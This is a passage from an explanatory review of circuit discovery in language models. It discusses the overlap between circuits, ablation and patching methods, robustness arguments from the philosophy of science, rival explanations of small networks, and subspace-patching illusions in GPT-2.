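In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and repeated runs on the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words. In every model, changing the band lowered the overlap by about 0.03 or less compared with repeating the search on the same band.

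The circuits from these repeated runs also worked equally well. A circuit from one run got 99–102% as many answers right on another run's prompts as on its own, although in the largest model only about a quarter of the edges appeared in all three runs.

The researchers tested whether the edges found for only one band were specialised by adding them to a core of edges found in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the edges' own band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

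The researchers also ran a test that didn't depend on the circuits. They took the residual stream at the final token from a prompt in one band and put it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band did better by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is probably their strongest evidence that the bands share a mechanism, because the result can't be an artefact of how ACDC chooses edges. But it tests only the end of the computation, after the model has found the answer, so the model could still reach the answer by different routes in different bands.

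#### Why the scoring has to respect edges

In the largest model, the core of edges found in all five conditions got only 12% of answers right. Keeping every outgoing edge inflated accuracy there by 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. A researcher who used only this looser test would have had no reason to suspect that the core was incomplete.

#### Would the tests have detected two mechanisms?

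Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a single token at the start of each prompt indicated which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. Seven models learned both rules, and ablation confirmed that six of them relied on attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for recall.

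The researchers ran the same analysis on those six models. Circuits from repeated runs on one rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, which is not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are cleanly separated, though the mechanisms in a large language model may be much less separate.

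#### A check with other ablation methods

These results mostly depend on replacing activations with values from corrupt prompts. When the researchers used mean activations instead, the core found in all five conditions got at most 0.5% of answers right in the three larger models and 28–32% in the two smaller ones.

The design of the corrupt prompts may explain much of this failure. Each corrupt prompt differed from the clean one only where the sequence repeated, so at earlier positions the replaced edges still carried the correct information about the original sequence. Averaging over many prompts removes that information. The core may be able to use the earlier sequence when the rest of the model supplies it, but not to do the whole task alone.

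Under mean ablation, edges specific to one band still helped the other bands 66–96% as much as their own. The advantage on their own band was no longer statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that it had disappeared. In the largest model, the edges added 14 points on their own band and 9 points on the others, a larger relative difference than before. Zero ablation is even less informative because it left the three larger models with almost no correct answers.

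There is good evidence that rare and common words don't need different circuits, but the claim that a shared core does the copying depends on the ablation method. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found that circuits with different edges worked on each other's prompts. Its core, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions, recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy under corrupt-prompt replacement.

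### One mechanism or several?

Bayat Makou and colleagues think a search draws one circuit from a large set of interchangeable ones. If so, Mahale's 7,561 analyses might all describe the same mechanism. Mahale rejects this because the circuits didn't succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so their accuracy alone would produce nearly all of that agreement.

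A kappa that low shows that the circuits aren't interchangeable on individual prompts. But many of them barely performed the task. Pairs of 10-edge circuits agreed on 52% of prompts, and average accuracy at the low end was 51%, about the same as guessing between two names. Two circuits that are effectively guessing will have a kappa near zero whether or not their edges belong to the same mechanism. For these circuits, the low kappa is evidence that they don't work, and we can't infer from it whether the model has more than one way of doing the task.

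Mahale's better argument is that kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, even where accuracy reached 95%. Guessing can't explain such low agreement between circuits that accurate. But at 95% accuracy, kappa depends almost entirely on whether the circuits make the same few errors. Those errors may come from what each circuit leaves out or from the replacement values, and circuits that capture most of the same mechanism could easily differ in both.

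In the copying study, kappa was near zero even for circuits from repeated runs on the same band, and 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands. The repeated runs used one method on one kind of prompt, and their circuits worked almost equally well on each other's data, so a kappa near zero does not rule out a shared mechanism. A more informative comparison would include only accurate circuits, measure how closely their logit differences match on each prompt, and use runs that differ only in the random seed as the baseline.

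The copying study doesn't show that Mahale's circuits share a mechanism either. Its main comparisons used only ACDC, with settings chosen to give circuits that worked. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG as a check, its circuits overlapped with ACDC's by 0.28–0.60 at the same size. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy. At those sizes it also found little specialisation by band, which supports the conclusion about word frequency but doesn't show that different methods find equivalent circuits.

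#### When different prompts do need different circuits

Other changes to the prompts seem to matter more than word frequency. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) rewrote four tasks in several ways, such as adding a third person to the IOI sentences or making them passive, and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. Some failures were large. In a task where the model had to recall which object was in a given box, a circuit found on prompts about the first object scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

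The 43 is probably an underestimate of how often circuits are broadly shared, because Rai and colleagues counted any loss larger than the sampling noise as a failure. The many one-way results could also arise if one version needs everything the other does and more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms.

Overlap would have predicted these outcomes poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did. High overlap also doesn't show that two circuits do the same thing, at least at the level of heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG could return identical circuits for Boolean logic and IOI in the Gemma 2 models.

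A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran one search on a dataset split evenly between addition and the box task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Yet the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit found on the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the combined circuit's edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. Averaging over mixed prompts can therefore hide a difference between mechanisms, while random variation between runs can falsely suggest one.

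#### Circuits designed not to overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits for the same task. After finding one circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%, about twice what chance would give. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every prompt. Low overlap therefore doesn't mean that either circuit fails at the task.

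Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model normally contains many separate mechanisms for the task, but their own removal test gives some reason to doubt this. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism that the model normally uses for the task, accuracy should have stayed much higher. Perhaps the few shared edges are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is set to zero. The search favored circuits that work under that condition, so it could have found a combination of edges that the intact model doesn't rely on.

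Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious about what their circuits show. They distinguish between search noise, several small subgraphs that perform the same function, and several independent routes in the model. They think their results support the first two and are only consistent with the third. Testing for independent routes would require removing several circuits, separately and together, and checking whether the behaviour persists until the last one is removed.

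## How much agreement between methods is worth as evidence

When several methods find the same circuit, their agreement can be evidence that the circuit is not an artifact of the methods. Scientists in many fields use this argument, which philosophers of science call robustness. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the methods could all be wrong for the same reason.

### The argument from independent errors

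Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) describes robustness analysis as a search for results that stay the same across several independent ways of deriving or measuring them. If m methods are each wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is pᵐ. For three methods that are each wrong 20% of the time, that probability is 0.8%.

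Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes in 1983. If two kinds of microscope show the same structure in a cell, the structure is probably real, because they rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics" (quoted in Stegenga and Menon, 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*). The same fault is unlikely to affect both.

Even so, this kind of agreement has misled biologists. In the 1950s and 1960s they reported a pouch-like structure inside bacteria, which they called the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and in cells preserved in several ways. Biochemists purified it and spent years studying its function. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts of sample preparation. The two kinds of microscope work on different physics, but the artefacts were already in the samples. Similarly, a badly chosen corrupt prompt could cause the same error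 in every patching method that uses it.

Wimsatt used the term pseudorobustness for agreement between methods that seem independent but aren't. His example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Biologists on both sides of the debate had built twelve mathematical models, and nearly all of them implied that group selection rarely matters. But when the biologist Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker, and every model included at least three of them.

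### Three agreeing methods in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a proposed circuit has a 0.1 probability of being true before any tests. Each of three methods gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the circuit is true and 0.2 if it is false. One positive result is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as probable if the circuit is true as if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio.

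The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds here are 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. If all three methods support the circuit, the new odds depend on how the methods' errors are related.

- Independent errors: the ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds become 64 to 9, a probability of 0.88.
- Wholly shared errors: the three methods always give the same verdict, so the second and third add nothing. The ratio stays at 4, and the probability is 0.31.
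- A common artefact: for 10% of false circuits, something misleads all three methods at once. For the rest, they err independently.

In the third case, we keep each method's overall error rate at 0.2. If e is its error rate when the artefact is absent, then 0.1 + 0.9e = 0.2, so e is about 0.11. The probability that all three methods support a circuit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ = 0.101 if the circuit is false and 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is true. The likelihood ratio is about 5, so the probability that the circuit is true when all three methods support it is 0.36.

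So an artefact that affects one false circuit in ten removes most of the value of agreement. It would also be easy to overlook, because testing each method separately on known circuits would give exactly the same error rates as if the methods were independent.

More methods with the same weakness wouldn't help. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, because at least 10% of false circuits will always pass every test. In this example, two agreeing methods give a ratio of 5.8, three give 5.1 and five give only 3.3, less than one method gives alone. The ratio falls because each extra method has a 20% chance of missing a true circuit, which makes unanimous support for true circuits less likely, while false circuits that benefit from the artefact still pass every time.

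Stegenga and Menon also prove that several lines of evidence can together support a hypothesis less than one of them does alone, even if they rely on different materials and theories. This can't happen if the lines of evidence are independent in a stricter sense, meaning that once you know whether the hypothesis is true, knowing one result doesn't help you predict another.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

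Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that scientists don't usually need their methods to be independent. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Grains from other plants moved too, so the cause wasn't specific to the first species. He then saw the same motion in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting.

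Most of these experiments were nearly identical, and many faults could have affected all of them. They were still persuasive because each would probably have given a different result if some rival explanation had been right. By the early twentieth century, the best remaining explanation was that the liquid's own molecules were moving.

On Schupbach's account, agreement from a new method adds evidence for a hypothesis when that hypothesis predicts the agreement and a rival that hasn't yet been ruled out predicts a different result. It adds more when the rival was plausible and explained the earlier results well.

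In the artefact example, the circuit has a 0.36 probability of being true after three endorsements. There is a 0.63 probability that the artefact produced all three endorsements, and less than a 0.01 probability that they came from separate errors. Since nearly all the remaining doubt is about the artefact, a fourth endorsement adds much more if the artefact could not have produced it.

| Fourth method to endorse the circuit | Probability that the circuit is true |
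|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| One that the same artefact misleads | 0.31 |
| One with the usual error rates but unaffected by the artefact | 0.69 |
| One that always passes true circuits and never passes the artefact's | 0.98 |

The 0.98 is calculated on the assumption that the fourth method passes every other false circuit, which would make the method a poor test on its own. It is valuable here because it detects the one error that the other methods can't.

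Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account has limits when the agreement is between theoretical models. Ablation and patching are experiments on the network itself, so they are more like Brown's experiments than like the models of group selection.

### What circuit methods share

Most ablation and patching methods have several choices in common, and each could mislead them all.

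- The graph: nearly every search selects from the same attention heads, MLP blocks and edges. If a model spreads a piece of information across several heads, or keeps it in one small part of a head's output, a search over whole heads won't isolate it.
- The corrupt prompts: patching detects only information that differs between the clean and corrupt prompts.
- The output measure: a logit difference between two names can't detect a component that raises both equally.
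- One intervention at a time: real patching and its gradient estimates can both miss components that back each other up.

A shared assumption weakens the evidence from agreement only if the assumption is doubtful. Stegenga and Menon give the example of two instruments that both depend on wave optics, which nobody seriously doubts. In a transformer, a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so methods can safely share that part of the graph. It is much less certain that whole heads are the right units, or that a corrupt prompt changes only what the researcher meant to change.

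With this list, one can work out what a particular agreement adds.

| Methods that agree | What their agreement helps to rule out | What could still mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching and real patching | Errors in the gradient estimate | Corrupt prompts, output measure, backups |
| Zero and mean ablation | Damage that comes only from losing a constant output | Prompts, output measure, unnatural activations |
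| Noising and denoising | Effects that appear only in a clean or only in a corrupt run | Corrupt prompts, output measure |
| Patching single edges and learning a mask over all edges together | Effects that depend on the rest of the model being intact | Corrupt prompts, output measure |
| Patching with two different kinds of corrupt prompt | A peculiarity of one kind of prompt | Graph, output measure |
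| Patching and a correct prediction about new inputs | Most errors caused by the intervention itself | Other explanations that predict the same thing |

Agreement between attribution patching and real patching probably adds the least evidence about the mechanism. Agreement between zero and mean ablation also adds little when a component's average output is close to zero.

Changing the corrupt prompts seems to give the most evidence for the least effort. The IOI paper used this method to separate the name signal from the position signal.

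Methods can also lose their independence through calibration, which is less obvious. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, notes that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones. Circuit researchers have done much the same by judging new search algorithms on how well they recover circuits that people found by hand, especially the IOI circuit. Algorithms that do badly on this test are less likely to become popular, so the popular ones would tend to agree with the IOI circuit even if part of it were wrong.

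### When methods disagree

Stegenga's main objection is that evidence from different methods usually conflicts. For example, clinicians who had watched influenza outbreaks thought the virus spread by contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested it spread through the air. Scientists had no agreed way to combine such different kinds of evidence, and following the advice to use more methods had created this problem. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in these cases. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies that robustness is still valuable as a goal for researchers.

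Both points apply to circuits. A disagreement doesn't settle anything by itself, but it can lead researchers to find out why the methods differ.

Some disagreements are sampling noise. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to put confidence intervals on circuit scores and finds that some apparent differences between methods on IOI have no statistical support. Under the simplest guarantee Asiaee uses, it takes about 740 tests to measure a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Techniques that make use of low variance can need far fewer.

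In other cases, the methods measure different things. Asiaee treats each score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, so changing either set changes the claim. Suppose a researcher tests a simplified model of a network by swapping internal variables between inputs. The score measures how well the simplified model holds up under mild disturbance if each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped, and under severe disturbance if the chance is 50%. A high score at 10% and a low score at 50% therefore don't contradict each other.

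Zero ablation and resampling disagreed over the X-Proportion model because they address different questions, so neither result refutes a circuit proposed in answer to the other question. A failed test counts against a circuit only if it tested what the circuit's proponents claimed.

Some disagreement is also normal when a circuit is true. In the numerical example, all three methods support a true circuit only 51% of the time. If two methods support a circuit and a third does not, and their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 4, the same as from one supporting result alone.

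When the methods can share an artefact, the same split of two endorsements and one rejection is better evidence for the circuit than three endorsements. The likelihood ratio is about 13 rather than 5, and the probability that the circuit is true rises to 0.59. The artefact would have misled all three methods, so one rejection shows that it wasn't present. This assumes that an artefact misleads either every method or none, and real artefacts are probably less consistent. Even so, unanimous agreement can be a reason to look for a shared fault.

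### Does agreement predict correctness in known circuits?

The probabilities in the example are invented. Networks with known circuits are the obvious place to measure real ones. Perfect recovery of the circuits in two Tracr models is encouraging, but two compiled programs are a very small sample.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten models from InterpBench, a set of small transformers that researchers built to contain specified circuits. They also used four tasks whose circuits people had found by hand: IOI, "greater than", docstrings and acronyms.

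They compared pairs of circuits of the same size. To decide which was better, they ran each circuit on new prompts, replacing activations outside it with those from other prompts, and counted how often it gave the full model's answer. For "greater than", they counted valid answers instead. They then checked how often a faithfulness score based on KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher. The table gives the results for pairs of circuits found by the same search algorithm.

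| Replacement used for the faithfulness score | Hand-studied tasks, worse circuit preferred | InterpBench, worse circuit preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 18% | 9% |
| Mean | 28% | 12% |
| Zero | 41% | 29% |

Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better, so these figures favor it and don't show that it is the most accurate method. The figures for mean and zero ablation partly measure how often those methods rank circuits differently from resampling. On the hand-studied tasks, zero ablation's rankings matched those from resampling little more often than chance.

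In another experiment, they compared each InterpBench circuit with versions that had some edges swapped for others. Averaged over the ten models, the circuit that did worse got the better score in 3% of comparisons with resampling ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 31% with zero ablation. In one model, the score was wrong 72% of the time with zero ablation, by an average of 61 percentage points, and never with mean ablation. Researchers who used zero ablation on that model would usually have chosen an altered circuit over the one its designers built in.

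#### When three measures agree

The study's best evidence about agreement comes from comparing output measures. Geng and colleagues scored every pair of circuits by KL divergence, logit difference and a difference in probabilities, and counted how often all three ranked the worse circuit above the better one. From their counts, one can calculate how often the measures were wrong when they agreed, and compare this with the rate expected if their errors were independent. The figures combine all three replacement values and exclude pairs that performed equally well.

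| Circuits compared | Each measure alone is wrong | All three agree and are wrong, as a share of unanimous cases | Expected share with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, hand-studied tasks | 19–31% | 7% | 2% |
| Altered, InterpBench | 8–16% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Found by search, hand-studied tasks | 32–35% | 21% | 12% |
| Found by search, InterpBench | 24–38% | 20% | 7% |

Agreement between measures predicted the better circuit, but less well than it would if the measures' errors were independent. For the circuits that search algorithms found in InterpBench, unanimous preferences were wrong 20% of the time, while the best single measure was wrong 24% of the time. Adding two more measures made little difference for these circuits.

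This is partly expected, because all three measures come from the same runs of the model. Some comparisons are also harder than others, so the measures fail on the same ones even if their errors are otherwise unrelated.

Many of the failures were small too. When all three measures preferred the worse of two circuits found by search, the median gap in performance was 1 percentage point on the hand-studied tasks and 0.2 points on InterpBench. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values. On a task with one answer per prompt, a 1-point gap is therefore three answers out of 300, so some of these "worse" circuits may not be worse. The results for altered circuits are more reliable because the median gaps were larger, at 3 and 4.4 points.

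#### A fault that all ablation methods could share

Geng and colleagues suggest that these errors have a common cause. Overwriting everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and a circuit may score well because it still works with the altered inputs, not because it includes more of the real mechanism.

To test this, they chose 100 pairs for which the score had ranked the worse circuit higher, and restored the full model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking, and also reversed it on new prompts. This worked about equally well for resample, mean and zero ablation.

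The explanation is plausible, but the test is weaker than the 96 makes it look. It involved trying up to 50 restorations for each pair, with no control condition to show how often other changes of the same size would reverse a preference. Restored activations can also give a circuit information it wouldn't have computed. If the explanation is right, though, agreement between zero, mean and resample ablation can't rule out this kind of error, because all three change the circuit's inputs.

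#### What a direct test would need

Geng and colleagues measured whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers, which they acknowledge it could do without being the real mechanism. Their agreement results also compare output measures under one ablation at a time. The results therefore don't show how often a circuit is correct when several ablation methods find it.

A direct test would apply every method to many true and false circuits in networks with known mechanisms, and record which methods support each circuit. Error rates for each method alone wouldn't be enough, because they don't show whether the methods share an artefact. The researchers would also have to decide which edges belong to the known circuit. In one InterpBench model, the benchmark lists 30 edges, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 587 to reproduce how the benchmark runs the circuit. A method that returned only the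 30 could be scored as fully correct or badly incomplete, depending on which set of edges the researchers used.

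## Choosing between rival explanations

If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention used, agreement among those interventions can't favour either one, however many there are.

### What an experiment can settle

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, put this limit into mathematics. They count a claim about a mechanism as certified when an experiment can assert it with a probability of error of at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. The number of trials this takes depends on how well an average trial distinguishes the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. They call this quantity the information distance, D*, and prove that a procedure sure to certify a true claim needs an average of at least

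log(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so a distance of 0.1 requires at least 30 trials and a distance of 0.01 at least 300. If the distance is zero, no number of trials is enough.

One example compares two small networks of noisy units. The first is recurrent (its units feed back into one another), and the second passes its signal down a chain. At a certain delay after the input, both networks produce each output with the same probability, so experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell them apart. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials. In other networks, a single intervention on a hidden unit could break a tie that remained no matter how long the recordings were.

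Networks that behave identically can also have different circuits. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks to 100% accuracy on one task and looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in each. This set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in one.

### Two routes to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of rival circuits. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to components A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The circuit could be A alone, B alone or both. Zeroing everything outside the proposed circuit gives all three proposals a perfect faithfulness score. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the combined circuit but leaves A and B tied, because they are interchangeable.

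Setting one component to 1 while the input is 0 breaks the tie:

| Proposed circuit | Predicted output, A set to 1 | Predicted output, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |

Noising would also work, even though a search based on noising misses both components of an OR gate. Setting A to 0 while the input is 1 leaves the output at 1. If A were the whole circuit, the output would fall to 0, so finding no effect rules that proposal out.

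If one of the candidates is exactly right, adding interventions can only reduce the number that fit perfectly. But here the experimenter knew which components to set, whereas in a large network most of the difficulty is in finding interventions that separate the candidates.

### How many explanations can fit

Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations of their tiny XOR network pass the field's usual tests. They searched in two ways.

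- Circuit first: 85 circuits were always right when run on their own. They had an average of 535.8 consistent readings as logic gates each, or about 45,500 in total.
- Algorithm first: they took two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for each formula's intermediate steps, using interchange interventions as the test. They found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

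Another XOR network of the same size contained 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 interpretations. Of all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, four matched this network perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from eight to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their interchangeable copying circuits are an example of the same problem in language models.

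These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit, and the first two differ only in what the output neuron does with the two neurons that feed it. On one reading it reverses the first neuron and ignores the second. On the other it outputs 1 only when the first is 0 and the second is 1. Those two neurons take the following values:

| Network's inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
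|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two neurons are never both 0 on an ordinary run, so the two readings agree on every such run. We could tell them apart by running the network on inputs 0 and 1 and patching in the second neuron's value from the run on 1 and 1. Both neurons would then be 0, so the output should be 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second.

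The circuit-first search includes no such intervention, so many of its ties may come from weak testing. Stronger tests don't remove every tie, since four formulas passed the interchange interventions in the same network. One could also object that the patch creates a combination that never occurs when the network computes XOR, so the result may not help explain that computation.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to rival explanations. Researchers could accept more than one explanation, provided each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. They could also adopt stricter criteria. Simplicity probably isn't enough, because it seems wrong to reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra node. A more promising criterion would require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component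 out. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Unique explanations may, however, be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

Accepting several explanations is reasonable if they lead to the same conclusions in every intended use. It is riskier if the goal is to predict behaviour on new kinds of input, because explanations that fit the old data equally well may make different predictions there.

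### A constant signal or an answer to the question?

When methods give different results, the differences can decide between rival explanations. Yavuz's experiment with 12 neurons and ten questions about capital cities is a clear example. Each question had two options, labelled A and B. Yavuz chose the neurons from two layers, half for the measured effect of zeroing them and half for a gradient estimate of that effect, and made every intervention at the last token. The margin was the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other.

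These neurons looked like a good find by the usual standards. Besides the comparison with random neurons, Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets and found that the neurons' effects added up almost perfectly. Zeroing the same neurons also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

The ablated components might hold information about the particular question, or they might supply a steady signal that the model needs for every question. Zeroing them should lower the margin in either case. The other replacements should lower it only if the components hold information specific to the question.

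| Replacement | Specific information predicts | Steady signal predicts | Observed fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A fall | A fall | 27% |
| Mean over other questions | A fall | No change | 0% |
| Value from a question with the same correct letter | A fall | No change | 0% |
| Value from a question with the other correct letter | A fall | No change | −1% |

The last row is also evidence against the idea that the neurons carry the correct letter. The recorded activations also fit the steady-signal explanation, since a neuron's value on one question typically differed from its average on the others by 0.12, while its typical size was 2.53.

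The evidence for a steady signal is strong, but only for these neurons and these prompts. Choosing neurons by the effect of zeroing them favours neurons with large constant outputs, so the result doesn't show that the model lacks neurons with question-specific information. Every prompt was also a question about a capital in the same two-option format, so the signal might mark that format or be present in all text. Replacing the neurons' values with ones from a different task would help distinguish these possibilities.

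### Disjoint groups that each change the answer

Yavuz's second study used questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, Simba, the bridge. Yavuz tested three models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on 20 such questions and analyzed only those where a model got both separate facts and the combined question right by a sufficient margin.

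For each question, Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question about the bridge ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions analysed | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Patching made the model prefer the bridge | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| The generated answer began with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Random neurons made the model prefer the bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
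| Two groups with no shared neuron could each do it | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The full 12 were rarely necessary. The smallest group that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons.

Simple addition can explain the last row even if there is no redundancy, meaning that neither group backs up the other. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 when patched. If the margin starts at 2, patching any five neurons reverses the preference, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the margin starts at 4, reversing the preference takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six.

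The data fit this account. Among the questions where the full patch worked, disjoint groups existed for 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 and four of the 13 with a margin of 4 or above. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this exact comparison is exploratory. More importantly, the combined effect of a group was about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted noticeably. Strong backups should produce larger interactions. But the selection favoured neurons that matter individually, so it could have missed backups that matter only when something else fails.

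It is also unclear whether the patch supplies the bridge or only disrupts the second step. When these models fail at two-fact questions, they typically answer with the bridge, so disruption alone could produce "Simba". Patching the same neurons with values from a different two-fact question removed a median of 85–92% of the margin, which suggests that disruption contributes a lot. But patching from the bridge question raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1, while zeroing a separately chosen group raised it by only 2.7, even though zeroing lowered the correct answer's logit more.

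A better test would use a source question for which the two accounts predict different answers. The models can answer "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" While a model answers it, one could take the neurons that respond to a question about which country has the Pyramids of Giza and patch in their values from that question. The model should move towards "Egypt" if the neurons carry the source question's answer, and towards "France" if the patch only disrupts the second step.

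### When patching opens a new pathway

Even a patch that produces exactly the predicted answer can be misleading. Models often spread a feature over many neurons, so researchers sometimes patch a single direction in an activation instead of whole neurons. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

a + ((a′ − a) · v) v

where a is the activation on the current prompt and a′ is the activation on the source prompt. Everything perpendicular to v keeps its current value.

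*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden values. The network turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0, so the network copies x to the output through the third.

Patching the direction halfway between the first and second values, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third value, which normally carries the input.

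The patch works because the difference in the first value between the two runs sets the size of the change, and the change also moves the second value, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant, meaning that it barely varies on normal inputs but can change the output if moved. They call the result an interpretability illusion because the patched direction appears to carry information that the network sends by another route.

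#### The illusion in GPT-2

They looked for the same effect in the IOI circuit, where the S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Movers information about which position not to attend to. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and isn't part of the circuit found by hand. Its 3,072 neuron values feed only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected from its output.

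Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in this block that, when patched, made the model act as if the two names had swapped positions. They also found one in the residual stream just after the block. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
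|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

(No part of the residual stream is truly disconnected, so there they used the part that the Name Movers' queries don't read.)

Patching the MLP direction had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP block's weights with random ones, which is hard to explain if the direction reflects something the block learned.

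#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as reflecting how a network represents information, and they criticise both the test and the evidence.

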